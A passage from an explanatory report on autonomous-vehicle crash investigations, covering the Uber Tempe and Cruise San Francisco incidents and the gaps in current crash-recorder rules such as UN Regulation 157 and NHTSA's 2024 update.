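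But an attribution for the classifier could not have revealed the two design choices that did so much damage, because the loss of the object's history and the one-second delay came from rules in other parts of the software. Even a perfectly faithful heat map could have led investigators to concentrate on the neural network.

Rerunning the recorded data was more informative. Uber later did this with revised software and told the NTSB that the new version would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This was the company's own test of one crash, so it doesn't show that the new software was safe in general. Investigators could also rerun the data changing one thing at a time, for instance keeping the object's history but leaving the delay in place, to see how much each choice contributed.

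### Later crashes and recording rules

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise's lawyers, found from the car's data that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car therefore moved out of traffic when it should have stayed still.

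Although the records existed, Cruise's early reports to US regulators left out the dragging. In 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reporting. Recording rules therefore need to give investigators access to the data as well as require companies to keep it.

Current rules for cars require much less data than the Tempe investigators had. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, requires a recorder that logs the software version and when the system turns on or off, issues a takeover request to the driver or begins an emergency manoeuvre. In Tempe, such a recorder would have shown that the system was on until the last moment, but not that it had misclassified Herzberg as a vehicle.

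US rules for ordinary crash recorders have the same gap. In December 2024, the road safety regulator NHTSA extended the required recording before a crash from 5 seconds to 20 and raised the rate from two readings a second to ten. The recorders store data such as speed and braking, but the rule doesn't require them to store what an automated system identified in front of the vehicle. In 2017, after a fatal crash involving a Tesla on Autopilot, the NTSB had recommended that the government define the data needed to understand automated control systems. Under these two rules, someone investigating another crash like the one in Tempe would still depend on whatever the manufacturer had chosen to log.
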